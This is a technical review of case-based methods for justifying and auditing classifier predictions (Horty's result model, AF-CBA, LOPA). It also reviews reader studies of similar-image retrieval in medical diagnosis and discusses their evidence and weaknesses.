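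With accurate records, the nearest cases give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent without them. That falls to 65 per cent if a quarter of the records are wrong, and to 50 per cent if half are. The cases stop helping once about 42 per cent of the records are wrong. If the nearest cases were less similar and gave the right answer only 60 per cent of the time with accurate records, they would stop helping once 25 per cent of the records were wrong.

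Marking which cases apply, as Chen and Zhang do, could raise the 80 per cent by removing cases that only look similar. It might also reduce the influence of the facts, since the model compares cases one at a time instead of judging the request as strong or weak. Neither study tested this, but it would be a useful experiment because marking adds little to the cost of a system that already gives the cases to a language model.

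How a system should handle an uncertain case depends on whether past decisions or a written policy define the standard. If past decisions define it, as in a community's moderation, the new decision should depend on them, and the main safeguard is to keep the records accurate. If a written policy defines it, the system can run the language model twice, once with the recorded outcomes and once with those outcomes reversed. If the decision changes, it depends on the records, and a person should check those records against the policy before the decision takes effect.

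## When does a past case compel an outcome rather than merely resemble the new one?

The systems described so far use a past case because it resembles the new one. Lawyers often make the stronger claim that a precedent compels an outcome. If a bank refused a loan to someone with a modest income and no debts, it should also refuse one to someone with a lower income and large debts, unless something else favors the second applicant. Lawyers call this a fortiori ("from the stronger") reasoning. The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal test, the result model, which researchers have since used to classify cases and to justify the outputs of other classifiers.

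### The result model

The model compares cases on dimensions. A dimension is a feature with a direction, so that moving one way along it favours one outcome and moving the other way favours the opposite outcome. A yes/no feature is a dimension with two values. The central definition is:

a past case with outcome *s* forces *s* on a new case if, on every dimension, the new case favours *s* at least as much as the past case did

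If no past case forces either outcome, the new case is undecided. A case base is consistent if no past case in it forces an outcome on another case that was decided the opposite way.

Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, apply the model to fraudulent web shops. Their example has three past cases:

| Past case | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Recorded outcome |
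|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | yes | yes | yes | 10 | trustworthy |
| Shop 2 | no | no | yes | 5 | untrustworthy |
| Shop 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 | untrustworthy |

A trustmark (registration with a company that vouches for shops) and a page of terms and conditions favour "trustworthy". Complaints and a fake payment option (a safe payment method that the shop displays but customers cannot use) favour "untrustworthy".

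Suppose a new shop matches Shop 1 except that it has only 3 complaints. It is at least as good as Shop 1 on every dimension, so Shop 1 forces the outcome "trustworthy". If the shop with 3 complaints were the past case instead, it would not force that outcome for an otherwise identical shop with 10.

A search by distance could give a different answer. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the new shop is 7 away from Shop 1 but about 1.4 from Shop 3, which was untrustworthy. If the system first divides the number of complaints by 10, Shop 1 becomes the nearest, at 0.7, and Shop 3 is about 1.0 away. Forcing doesn't depend on scaling, because it uses only the order of the values on each dimension. The designer doesn't have to choose scales or weights, but must correctly specify which direction on each dimension favors which outcome.

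A nearest-neighbour search always returns a past case, but the result model often returns nothing, because a single unfavourable difference stops a past case from forcing its outcome. Suppose each yes/no feature is present in half of all cases, independently of the others. A new case then has a 3/4 chance of being at least as strong as a given past case on each feature. Its chance of being at least as strong on all of them is about 32 per cent with four features, 6 per cent with ten and 0.3 per cent with twenty. Recording more features makes a forced outcome safer but rarer, so the case base has to grow to compensate.

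### What the reviewer should investigate

Some facts about a new case may be missing. In the web-shop application, the number of complaints comes from a register, and the trustmark company can confirm a registration. A program searches the site's code for a link to the terms page, and it sometimes misses one. An analyst has to start a purchase to detect a fake payment option, which takes time.

Odekerken and colleagues therefore check whether a case is stable, meaning that the missing facts could not change its result. Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, a terms page and 4 complaints, but nobody has checked its payment option. Shop 1 had a fake payment option and more complaints but was still recorded as "trustworthy". Shop 1 therefore forces the same outcome for the new shop whether or not the new shop's payment option is fake, so the analyst doesn't need to check it.

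Now take a shop with no trustmark and 6 complaints, where both the terms page and the payment option are uncertain:

| Terms page | Fake payment option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | untrustworthy (forced by Shop 3) |
| no | yes | untrustworthy (forced by Shops 2 and 3) |
| yes | no | undecided |
| no | no | undecided |

The result depends only on the payment option. In general, a missing fact is relevant if the other missing facts could be filled in so that changing this one alone would change the result. The system prompts the analyst to check the payment option. If it is fake, the result is "untrustworthy" and she can stop.

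If the payment option is genuine, the precedents leave the case undecided whatever the terms page shows, and the analyst has to use her own judgement. The terms page may well matter to that judgement. We call a fact "relevant" here only if it can affect which outcome the precedents force, so a fact that isn't relevant in this sense can still bear on the right answer.

Testing for stability is usually fast. Six unknown features with six possible values each allow 46,656 combinations, but if the values of each feature can be ranked from worst to best, the program needs to test only the most and least favourable combinations. If those two give the same result, so do all the others.

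This output is more useful to a reviewer than a list of neighbours because it identifies a fact to check and shows what each answer would imply. But it has a serious weakness, which is that it depends on the precedent being correct. Shop 1 is a strange precedent because it has a fake payment option but was recorded as trustworthy. If that record is wrong, the system will classify every shop with a trustmark, a terms page and at most 10 complaints as trustworthy. It will also recommend not checking the payment option, the fact most likely to expose the error. Analysts should read the precedent behind a stable result before using that result to skip a check.

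Odekerken and colleagues report that a national police force has implemented a simplified version of the system. The analyst makes the final decision and may disagree with a forced result. If she does, she cannot simply add the new case with her decision, because that would make the case base inconsistent. She can leave the case out, remove the past cases that conflict with it, correct the facts recorded for those cases, or correct the facts of the new one. This makes her look for the source of the disagreement, which may be an old mistake, a change in how people interpret a feature, or an unusual shop. Leaving the case out is the easiest option but the least informative, because the next analyst will get the same forced result without learning that a colleague rejected it.

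### Arguing from a precedent that falls short

Many new cases are better than every useful precedent in some ways and worse in others. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, deal with these through a game between two players, both run by the program. The method later became known as a fortiori case-based argumentation, or AF-CBA. A classifier predicts an outcome, the proponent defends the prediction and the opponent attacks it, using these moves:

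- **Citing.** The proponent cites a past case that had the predicted outcome and as few relevant differences from the new case as possible. A difference is relevant only if it makes the new case weaker for that outcome.
- **Distinguishing.** The opponent points to the dimensions on which the new case is weaker.
- **Compensating.** The proponent replies that the new case is stronger on other dimensions and that these make up for the weakness.
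- **Counterexample.** The opponent cites a past case with the opposite outcome. The proponent can answer by showing that compensation removes every relevant difference from the original precedent.

A player who cannot move loses. The prediction counts as justified if the proponent can win against every possible reply, and the user sees the winning moves as a diagram.

Suppose a classifier predicts that a shop with a trustmark, a terms page, a genuine payment option and 14 complaints is trustworthy. The proponent cites Shop 1 in support. The opponent objects that the new shop has four more complaints than Shop 1. The proponent replies that the new shop's payment option is genuine, while Shop 1's was fake. The opponent then cites Shop 3 as a counterexample. The proponent answers that once the payment option has offset the extra complaints, no relevant differences remain between the new shop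 and Shop 1, and the opponent has no further moves.

Deciding whether a genuine payment option outweighs four complaints requires a judgement about web shops, which the rules of the game cannot provide. Prakken and Ratsma deliberately left open which dimensions can compensate for which, so that this could be specified for each field.

### A justification for every prediction

Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) explain in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* that the proponent in the original game may compensate for a weakness with nothing, in effect declaring that the difference doesn't matter. This matters a great deal for audit because it guarantees the proponent a win, so the method can justify any prediction, right or wrong.

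A new shop might have a trustmark, a terms page, a fake payment option and 14 complaints. It is the same as Shop 1 except that it has more complaints, and it has no advantage over Shop 1 to offset them. If the classifier predicts "trustworthy", the proponent cites Shop 1 and dismisses the extra complaints. If the classifier predicts "untrustworthy", the proponent cites Shop 3 and replies that the new shop's many complaints outweigh its trustmark. The user gets a complete argument with a real precedent for either prediction.

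The existence of a justification is therefore no evidence that the prediction is right, just as agreement among neighbours is no evidence when the search is limited to the predicted class. The argument's content can still be informative. Prakken and Ratsma aim to show under which assumptions the output can be justified, and they regard this as giving users grounds for criticism. They do not claim to show how the classifier reached its output, which their method cannot observe. In the example, "trustworthy" rests on the assumption that 14 complaints are no worse than 10, and an analyst who sees that assumption can reject it. For this to work, the screen has to show plainly that the proponent offered nothing to compensate for the difference. It would also help to run the game for the opposite prediction and show both arguments, so that the analyst can compare their assumptions.

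*Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) gives a fictional example in which a telephone company's classifier predicts that a customer called Charlie will stay. The proponent of the prediction cites Alice, who stayed. The opponent objects that Alice received a gift and Charlie did not, and the proponent replies that Charlie attended a company event. But according to the example's table, Alice attended it too. Charlie has no advantage over her on any of the four features, so nothing makes up for the missing gift. A reader who doesn't check the table will probably still find the reply reasonable.

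In the same paper, Peters and colleagues propose a version of AF-CBA that cites the classifier's earlier predictions in place of labelled data. This is useful when the labelled data are confidential, belong to a supplier or no longer exist, and they have met such situations at the Netherlands National Police. They tested the idea on data from 7,032 telephone customers, training a classifier on half of them and adding its predictions for the other half to the case base one by one. Each new case had about as many precedents available as with the true labels, and the case base contained fewer contradictions.

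This case base has fewer contradictions partly because of the classifier's errors. A customer who left unexpectedly appears in it as one who stayed, because that is what the classifier predicted. If the classifier makes the same mistake about a whole group of customers, every precedent from that group will support the next mistake. Peters and colleagues accept that misclassifications enter the case base, but they count it as an advantage that the justifications come closer to what the classifier has learnt. They insist that users know which version they are looking at. This version may suit someone who wants to study the classifier's behaviour, but a reviewer who wants to catch its errors needs outcomes from another source.

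### Precedents as the classifier

In their 2026 paper, Peters and colleagues removed the guarantee and had AF-CBA make the predictions itself. The program plays the game once for each outcome. An advantage can compensate for a weakness only if it is important enough. Peters and colleagues measured importance by SHAP values from a separate classifier and required the compensating features to be more than three times as important as those they offset. The "global" method measures importance over the whole case base, while the "conditional" method learns rules that divide the cases into groups and measures importance within each group.

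The game can now justify one outcome, both or neither. When it justifies both or neither, the program predicts whichever outcome is more common in the data. The table gives the results of the conditional method, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation, next to those of a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Task | Share of majority class | Accuracy, all cases: AF-CBA / random forest | Cases with exactly one justified outcome | Accuracy on those cases: AF-CBA / random forest |
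|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to a master's programme | 92% | 92% / 92% | 86% | 93% / 94% |
| Customers leaving a telephone company | 73% | 77% / 79% | 71% | 82% / 82% |
| Suicide attacks among terrorist incidents | 95% | 95% / 98% | 76% | 98% / 99% |
| Reoffending (the COMPAS data) | 66% | 67% / 66% | 14% | 75% / 71% |

AF-CBA looks competitive over all cases, but always predicting the majority class would have done nearly as well on three of the four tasks. On COMPAS, the program could justify both outcomes for 86 per cent of the people, so the default made most of the predictions. Peters and colleagues warn that the default effectively acts as the classifier when few cases have a single justified outcome.

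They also conclude that when AF-CBA justifies exactly one outcome, it tends to be right more often than the other models. The evidence for this is thin. On held-out test data, AF-CBA and the random forest were both 73 per cent accurate on these cases in COMPAS, a comparison that covers only 196 people. AF-CBA was less accurate than the random forest on the other three tasks, by five percentage points for admissions and about one for the other two.

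More promisingly, the random forest, too, was more accurate on these cases than on the rest. The difference was clearest with the global method, which found a single justified outcome for only 19 per cent of the telephone customers. The random forest was right on 94 per cent of those, compared with 79 per cent overall. A system could therefore let the random forest decide the cases with a single justified outcome and send the others to the fallback. Nobody has yet tested whether this would select cases better than the random forest's own confidence score.

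Peters and colleagues suggest reversing the usual order of a retrieval fallback, so that AF-CBA decides first and a less interpretable classifier acts as backup when the precedents justify both outcomes or neither. Judging by the table, if the random forest were the backup, overall accuracy would differ from that of the random forest alone by less than about one percentage point on every task. The reason to use this arrangement is therefore that people can follow more of the decisions.

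That benefit is least certain when the backup decides. Peters and colleagues note that AF-CBA could still justify the backup's predictions. But where neither outcome had a justification, it would have to bring back the empty compensation it had just ruled out. Where both outcomes had one, it would show the user only one side of a balanced dispute. It would be more honest to send these cases to a person and explain why the precedents didn't settle them.

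The arguments also have to be short enough to read. The diagram of winning moves averaged 2.4 branches for the telephone customers but 72 for COMPAS, where one diagram had 1,093. Peters and colleagues compare this favourably with a decision tree for the same data, which had 1,993 end points. However, checking a single prediction in a decision tree means following only one path, which averaged about 15 steps, while a winning strategy in the game has to cover every branch.

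### When precedents conflict

The result model works best with a consistent case base, but real case bases are rarely consistent. In their 2023 paper, Peters and colleagues measured the share of cases responsible for contradictions in six datasets. In four of them, the share was zero for online payment fraud, 8 per cent for telephone customers, 17 per cent for US Supreme Court decisions and 21 per cent for COMPAS. Some contradictions come from labelling mistakes, and others arise because the recorded features leave out something that influenced the decision.

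Peters and colleagues give each precedent a score for authoritativeness rather than deleting cases until the rest agree, which would hide the disagreement. The simplest version takes all past cases that are at least as strong for the precedent's outcome as the precedent itself and calculates the share that received that outcome. If three did and one did not, the score is 0.75. Favoring precedents with higher scores removed almost all contradictory citations in the six datasets. But the contradictory cases remain in the case base, and a reviewer would probably want to know about the one case in four that went the other way.

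In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025) present the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator (LOPA), which turns such scores into a prediction with a stated confidence. They tested it on 201 US court opinions about whether police had enough suspicion of drug offences to prolong a traffic stop. Annotators had recorded up to 18 factors in each case, such as nervous behaviour or a refusal to consent to a search, and every factor favours suspicion. A past finding of suspicion therefore applies to a new case with at least the same factors, and a past finding of no suspicion applies to a new case with no additional factors.

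LOPA first estimates the reliability *r* of each precedent, which is how often courts reached the same outcome in the other cases to which it applies. It then drops redundant precedents. If two findings of suspicion apply and the factors of one include all the factors of the other, it keeps the one with more factors. Finally, it combines the *K* precedents that remain:

odds of suspicion = (prior odds)^(1 − *K*) × product of *r*/(1 − *r*) over precedents for suspicion × product of (1 − *r*)/*r* over precedents against it

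The prior odds are the odds of suspicion among all the past cases. Each reliability already reflects them, so the exponent 1 − *K* stops the formula from counting them *K* times. Suppose the prior odds are even, two precedents for suspicion have a reliability of 0.6, and one against it has a reliability of 0.9. The odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so the probability of suspicion is 20 per cent. A simple count of precedents would have favoured suspicion by two to one. (LOPA also repeats the calculation with many plausible values of each reliability, because an estimate from three cases is less certain than one from thirty.)

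Morello and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. The court found no suspicion although the driver was nervous, refused consent and gave suspicious answers. Two precedents for suspicion and one against it applied. LOPA dropped one of the two as redundant, gave more weight to the precedent against suspicion, and predicted the court's decision correctly, while a majority count did not.

Across 30 random splits of the data into training and test cases, LOPA made a prediction for 86 per cent of the test cases. When the rest were assigned the majority class, its average F1 was 75.4 per cent, compared with 75.1 for a simple majority count and 74.0 for a random forest. These differences are small for test sets of about 40 cases. LOPA's clearer advantage is that it cited fewer precedents, with an average of 2.5 per decision, compared with 6.1 for an earlier method that also weights precedents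 by reliability.

Its confidence score is also useful. When Morello and colleagues raised the minimum confidence for accepting a prediction, coverage fell and F1 generally rose. They call the score calibrated, but this test shows only that more confident predictions are more often right, which is not enough to establish calibration.

When LOPA's threshold was set to give about the same coverage as a rule requiring unanimous precedents, LOPA declined many cases in which every precedent agreed, because those precedents were unreliable. It kept some cases with conflicting precedents because the stronger side was much more reliable. A screen that shows only how many precedents agree would mislead reviewers in both situations.

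### Features without a single direction

All these methods assume that increasing a feature's value always supports the same outcome, but this is not true of many features. Peters and colleagues give the example of blood pressure, which can indicate illness when it is very low or very high. The result model would need to replace blood pressure with something like the distance from a healthy range. The number of complaints about a web shop can also mislead, because a large honest shop may receive more than a small fraudulent one. Complaints per sale would be a better dimension if the police could obtain the sales figures.

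In their experiments, Peters and colleagues derived the directions from the data, using simple correlations in 2023 and logistic regression coefficients in 2026. This is convenient, but a correlation over the whole case base may not hold for a particular group. A wrong direction does more harm here than a poor weight does in a distance measure, because it can make a difference that should defeat a precedent seem to strengthen it. A domain expert should therefore confirm each direction.

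Features can also depend on each other. Prakken and Ratsma point out that their model cannot represent a factor that favours an outcome only when another factor is present. They consider it less suitable for explaining classifiers that rely on such combinations, as many of the most accurate ones do.

A yes/no factor can also hide differences in strength. In the traffic-stop data, the factor "vehicle contents suggest drugs" covers both a strong smell of marijuana, which tends to appear in cases where courts found suspicion, and syringes, which tend to appear in cases where they did not. Morello and colleagues expect a graded dimension to remove some of the contradictions.

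Legal theorists are debating a related problem in hierarchical versions of the model, where basic facts establish intermediate factors, which in turn support the outcome. Trevor Bench-Capon has objected that such models give wrong results in some cases, because different facts can establish the same intermediate factor more or less strongly. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that some of his examples treat the intermediate factors as dimensions, and that a version of the model with dimensions can handle them. Both sides therefore accept that strength matters, so when a fallback retrieves two cases with the same factors, they may not be equally strong.

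Relying only on outcomes that precedents force may also reduce accuracy. Peters and colleagues cite a study of medical assessments for Dutch driving licences, with more than 30,000 cases, in which ordinary case-based reasoning was the most accurate method. A hybrid of the two approaches also did better than methods that used forcing alone.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of experiments with human users, which Prakken and Ratsma called for in 2022 and Peters and colleagues called for again in 2023 and 2026. The published experiments measure accuracy, contradictions and the size of the arguments, so they cannot show whether a reviewer who sees a forcing precedent is better at noticing a wrong output than one who sees five neighbours. A useful experiment would measure how often reviewers reject wrong predictions that the program can defend only with an empty compensation.

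## Do people judge better when they see similar cases and no recommendation?

The best evidence comes from reader studies, in which doctors diagnose medical images with known answers, here with and without content-based image retrieval, a search that returns similar images from earlier patients, usually with their diagnoses. In most of these studies the doctors became more accurate with retrieval, some by a wide margin. But the diagnoses shown with the retrieved images can reveal the answer, so better accuracy doesn't prove that the doctors compared the images. Also, none of the studies chose the images to be diagnosed because a classifier was uncertain about them, as a retrieval fallback would.

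### Skin images and a plain vote

*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested a cases-only display on one experienced dermatologist and eight residents (doctors in specialist training). Each doctor sorted 100 skin images into seven categories. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, now rotated by 180 degrees and shown with the six most similar images from the case base, each with a coloured border showing its diagnosis.

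| | Without similar images | With similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all nine readers | 62.2% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy, dermatologist | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy, average resident | 59.4% | 84.0% |
| Confidence in right answers (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 4.03 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 2.90 |
| Melanomas missed, out of 64 | 21 | 14 |
| Other conditions called melanoma | 171 | 81 |

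Gassner and colleagues don't report reading times. They also had no group that saw the images twice without help, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

A program that chose the most common diagnosis among the six images was right about 89 per cent of the time. The readers had the same six images and their own training, but on average they were right less often than the program. Only the dermatologist and one resident did better than it.

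Readers did not always follow the majority. The vote was right on about 803 of the 900 images and the readers on 764, so readers must have answered wrongly at least about 39 times when the vote was right. But this doesn't show that they were comparing images. They may have counted the labels and sometimes stubbornly kept their first answer, or the six labels may have been tied.

The informative images are the hundred or so on which the vote was wrong, because a reader who only counts labels will get them wrong, while one who compares the images may notice that the closest-looking one has a minority label. Readers in the study changed 224 wrong answers to right ones and 20 right answers to wrong ones, and 12 of those 20 new errors matched the vote. Twelve is a small number, but such an error was possible only when a reader had first been right about one of the hundred or so images. If readers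 had at first been right about 40 of them, they would have switched to the vote's wrong answer on 30 per cent. Gassner and colleagues don't report how many of these images readers got right at first.

Readers can also learn from the labels how common each condition is. Almost 80 per cent of the test images showed ordinary moles, so a reader who answered "mole" every time would have beaten the unaided average. Doctors in a clinic have good reason to suspect melanoma too often, because missing one is dangerous. Seeing six images, mostly of moles, would correct this habit even if readers didn't examine them closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because readers also missed fewer melanomas.

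### Why a recorded diagnosis can act as a recommendation

When a screen shows five images labelled "melanoma" and one labelled "mole", the reader can hardly avoid seeing an implied recommendation. In Gassner and colleagues' study, that recommendation was also close to what a classifier would have given, because the search used a classifier's own embedding, as in Ford and colleagues' digit experiments. Leaving the classifier's output off the screen therefore removed little of its influence.

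Following the labels can be entirely sensible. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, a reader is right 62 per cent of the time, the vote is right 89 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the vote is right is:

(0.89 × 0.38) / (0.89 × 0.38 + 0.11 × 0.62) ≈ 0.83

A reader who knew these rates could become more accurate by switching to the vote without looking at any images, but the diagnoses would not be auditable.

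An experiment could separate counting from comparing by giving different readers different parts of the display:

| Display | What a gain in accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Similar images without diagnoses | The images help by themselves |
| Only a count, such as "five melanoma, one mole" | The labels help by themselves |
| Similar images with diagnoses | The two together help |

If people judged no better with the full display than with the count alone, the images would not be helping them. The bank in the earlier example could run the same test by showing some of its fraud analysts only the share of neighbours that were fraudulent.

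### Lung and eye scans

Studies of lung scans use two overlapping names, diffuse parenchymal lung disease and interstitial lung disease, for a large group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, many of which look alike on a CT scan. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), radiologists decided when to search for similar scans, as they would in a clinic. In *AI co-pilot* (Haubold, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), residents could name up to three diagnoses for each scan. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) compared compulsory with optional use of the retrieval system. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested image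 retrieval on MRI scans of growths in and around the eye.

| Study | Readers and scans | Order | Accuracy | Time per scan | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists, 108 scans | Without search first; different scans with it 9 to 15 months later | 44.9% → 46.7% | 279 → 222 s | Not measured |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents, 50 scans | Without search first; same scans with it at least 3 months later | 18.4% → 33.6% | 206 → 251 s | Not reported |
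| Böttcher and colleagues, compulsory use | 2 residents, 14 scans | Without search first; same scans with it 6 weeks later | 35.7% → 46.4% | 166 → 145 s (medians) | High: 32% → 32%; low: 46% → 29% |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists, 48 scans (8 each) | Half the readers had the search first, half second | 63.2% → 73.6% | 260 → 257 s | Sufficient or high: 74% → 78% |

Rumberger and colleagues have the strongest design, because they balanced the order of the conditions so that practice would not favour either one. They found a gain of 10.4 percentage points, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

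Two of the abstracts make the results look better than these figures do. Böttcher and colleagues report a rise in accuracy from 35.7 to 53.6 per cent, but the first figure is for one set of 14 scans without the search and the second is for the other set with it. On the second set, accuracy was 53.6 per cent in both sessions, and the search was optional in both.

Röhrich and colleagues report that "overall" accuracy rose from 34.7 to 42.2 per cent, but these figures cover only the readings in which a radiologist looked something up. Accuracy in the other readings also rose, from 52.9 to 58.3 per cent, yet accuracy over all readings rose by only 1.8 points. This is possible because radiologists looked things up in 154 readings when the search was available, up from 95. If the extra lookups were for scans of middling difficulty, moving those scans from one group to the other would raise both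 groups' average accuracy even if no diagnosis changed.

The size of the gain also depends on what the unaided readers could consult. Röhrich, Böttcher, Rumberger and their colleagues allowed websites and books in both conditions, and found gains of 2 to 11 points. Haubold and colleagues allowed no reference material in the first round and found a gain of 15. The largest gains are in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System for the Differentiation* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021), which also compared the search with no help at all. Three novices and three residents read 50 lung scans, then read them again with the search two months later. One novice's accuracy rose from 18 to 84 per cent, another's from 28 to 82, and the third's from 44 to 90. The search came with a textbook and let readers enter clinical features such as smoking. Haubold and colleagues acknowledge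 that their study can't show whether the search is better than a good book.

The researchers ruled out practice as the main explanation. A year later, three readers read the scans without the search and then with it on the same day, and their scores rose again. But the search didn't make residents better at excluding diagnoses. Per resident, right diagnoses rose from about 9 to 17, while wrong ones stayed at about 84. Most of the additional right answers were in spaces residents had previously left blank.

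The search may also draw attention away from the patient's own scan. When Böttcher and colleagues required residents to use it, the median time residents spent looking at the scan fell from 104 seconds to 54, and the median time they spent on research rose from 31 seconds to 81. Some of the drop in viewing time came from familiarity, since the residents had seen the scans before, but viewing time fell by only about a fifth on the other set, where only experience changed between the two sessions. A reviewer who spends less time on the new case is less likely to notice how it differs from the old ones.

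### Confidence and agreement

A rise in confidence is harmless if accuracy rises with it. In Rumberger and colleagues' study, radiologists without the search were confident in 106 of 144 diagnoses and right in 91. With it, they were confident in 112 and right in 106, so their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, residents got three more of 28 diagnoses right and had low confidence in five fewer, but this is too little data to tell whether their confidence was justified.

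These totals don't show whether readers were confident about the right diagnoses. Gassner and colleagues also reported confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two widened from 0.63 to 1.13 points. Confidence became a better guide to accuracy, which counts in favour of the display. But readers differed widely. Five of the nine became more confident in their wrong answers, and one resident's confidence in them rose from 2.26 to 3.33. The comparison is also inexact because the wrong answers in the two rounds were partly about different images.

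Several studies report better agreement between readers as a further benefit. *Mind the gap*, a review of the field (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which nine readers classified 100 lung scans with the help of the three scans most similar to each. Both accuracy and agreement improved. But agreement is a benefit only when the shared answer is right, and if all readers see the same three scans and follow their labels, they will also agree more often on wrong answers.

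### Experts and less experienced readers

In some studies, novices gained the most. Pogarell and colleagues' novices gained 55 points on average, while Böttcher and colleagues reported a gain of 33 for the residents in the same study. Among Gassner and colleagues' readers, the two with the lowest starting scores, 38 and 44 per cent, each gained about 40 points, and the dermatologist gained 7. This pattern could come from learning from the images or from copying the vote, which was right 89 per cent of the time and would raise the lowest scores the most.

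Other results suggest instead that more experienced radiologists benefit more. In Röhrich and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for residents and 3.2 for fully qualified radiologists. Rumberger and colleagues compared readings done with only the search to readings done with only other references. Senior radiologists were right 77 per cent of the time with the search and 41 per cent with other references, while less senior board-certified radiologists were right 53 and 59 per cent of the time. Each of these four percentages is based on only 22 to 32 readings, so the differences may be chance.

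Böttcher and colleagues also had an expert read all 28 scans with the search. They counted a result as relevant if it helped with the decision or raised the reader's confidence. The expert rated the results relevant for 27 scans, compared with 11 of 28 for the residents when they had to use the search. The top result matched a pattern in the area the expert had marked in only 16 of the 24 abnormal scans. The other four scans were normal, and the expert must have rated the results relevant for at least three of them, even though the software's case base contains no normal lungs. The expert never read the scans without the search, and the study doesn't report the expert's accuracy, so the ratings show only that the expert was satisfied with the results.

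### Letting the reader change what counts as similar

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, often care about one feature of an image and want the search to ignore the rest. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built a search called SMILY that lets them say so in three ways:

- **By region.** The pathologist crops the image, and the system searches for matches to that part.
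- **By example.** The pathologist picks some of the results, and the system searches for images near the average of their embeddings.
- **By concept.** The pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

To make a slider, two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained the feature. A simple classifier then found the direction in the embedding that best separates images with the feature from images without it. Moving the slider shifts the search along that direction:

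new search point = image's embedding + slider setting × direction

If the image is at (0.40, 0.70), the direction is (0.20, −0.40) and the slider is at 0.5, the system searches around (0.50, 0.50). About 20 marked images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

In an early study, twelve pathologists each graded six images of prostate tissue on which other pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY, which gave them control over the search for similar images, for three and an ordinary list of similar images for the other three, in random order. On seven-point scales, they rated SMILY's results more useful (4.7 versus 3.7), trusted the system's capability more (6.0 versus 4.7) and reported less effort (2.8 versus 3.3). SMILY had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.55) or on confidence in the diagnosis (p = 0.7), but with 36 readings per condition the study could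 have detected only a large change in accuracy. It didn't test whether seeing similar images helps at all, because both conditions included them.

Refinement can also make the results agree with what the pathologist already thinks. Fused glands are one of the main signs that separate grade 4 prostate cancer from grade 3, so a pathologist who suspects grade 4 and asks for more fused glands will see more grade 4 images, whatever the patient's tissue looks like. The risk is greater when searching by example, because the new search uses only the images the pathologist picked and not the patient's image. Some pathologists still felt reassured when repeated refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they had in mind, though one worried about putting too much of his own interpretation into the search.

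Cropping is safer, because the search still starts from the patient's tissue. Pathologists also used it when the search kept returning a condition they hadn't considered. They wondered whether they had missed something, so they cut out the part that might be skewing the results and searched again. An auditable display should make this kind of checking possible. Cai and colleagues recognise the risk of confirmation bias and suggest that the system show refinements the user hasn't tried, or flag when a new search strengthens the case for a different diagnosis. Showing the original results beside the refined ones would be a simpler safeguard.

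In *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* (2025), three pathologists ran searches for 101 tissue images to check how reliable the results were. Testing the search is necessary, but a pathologist can see good matches and still make a wrong diagnosis.

### What a study of uncertain cases would add

The table gives invented results for 100 images, with totals close to those of Gassner and colleagues. The classifier is confident about 80 images and uncertain about the other 20.

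| Right answers | Confident (80) | Uncertain (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader without similar images | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Reader who copies the vote | 78 | 11 | 89 |
| Reader who compares the images | 74 | 15 | 89 |

Copying and comparing produce the same total number of right answers. But on the 20 images that would reach a fallback, comparing adds three right answers and copying loses one. If a study reported only the total, the two would look equally good.

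Rumberger and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that the search helps less on hard cases. For scans that readers called easy, accuracy was 66 per cent with other references and 91 per cent with the search alone. For hard scans it was 57 and 62 per cent, and for very hard ones 40 and 46. The gain on easy scans is probably too high, for the same reason as in Röhrich and colleagues' study. When the search was unavailable, readers made 43 of 144 diagnoses without consulting anything, and about 80 per cent of those were right. When it was available, they made only 11 that way, so many scans that they could have diagnosed from memory were counted in the search group and raised its average.

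With the search available, accuracy rose on 21 of the 48 scans but fell on 9. On three of those 9, it fell from two right answers out of three to none. With only three readings of each scan per condition, some of the falls will be chance. Rumberger and colleagues did not test whether confusing or irrelevant matches caused any of them, though the retrieved cases would be the obvious thing to check.

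Readers' difficulty ratings are a poor substitute for a trigger based on the classifier's uncertainty. A scan can be hard for a radiologist but easy for a classifier, and a reader may call a scan easy because the search has just returned a convincing match. SMILY's test images have the first problem, since Cai and colleagues chose them because pathologists had disagreed about them. A study of fallbacks should run the classifier, apply the trigger and show readers only the cases it refers. It should also report accuracy separately for cases where the majority label among the retrieved neighbours is right and cases where it is wrong.

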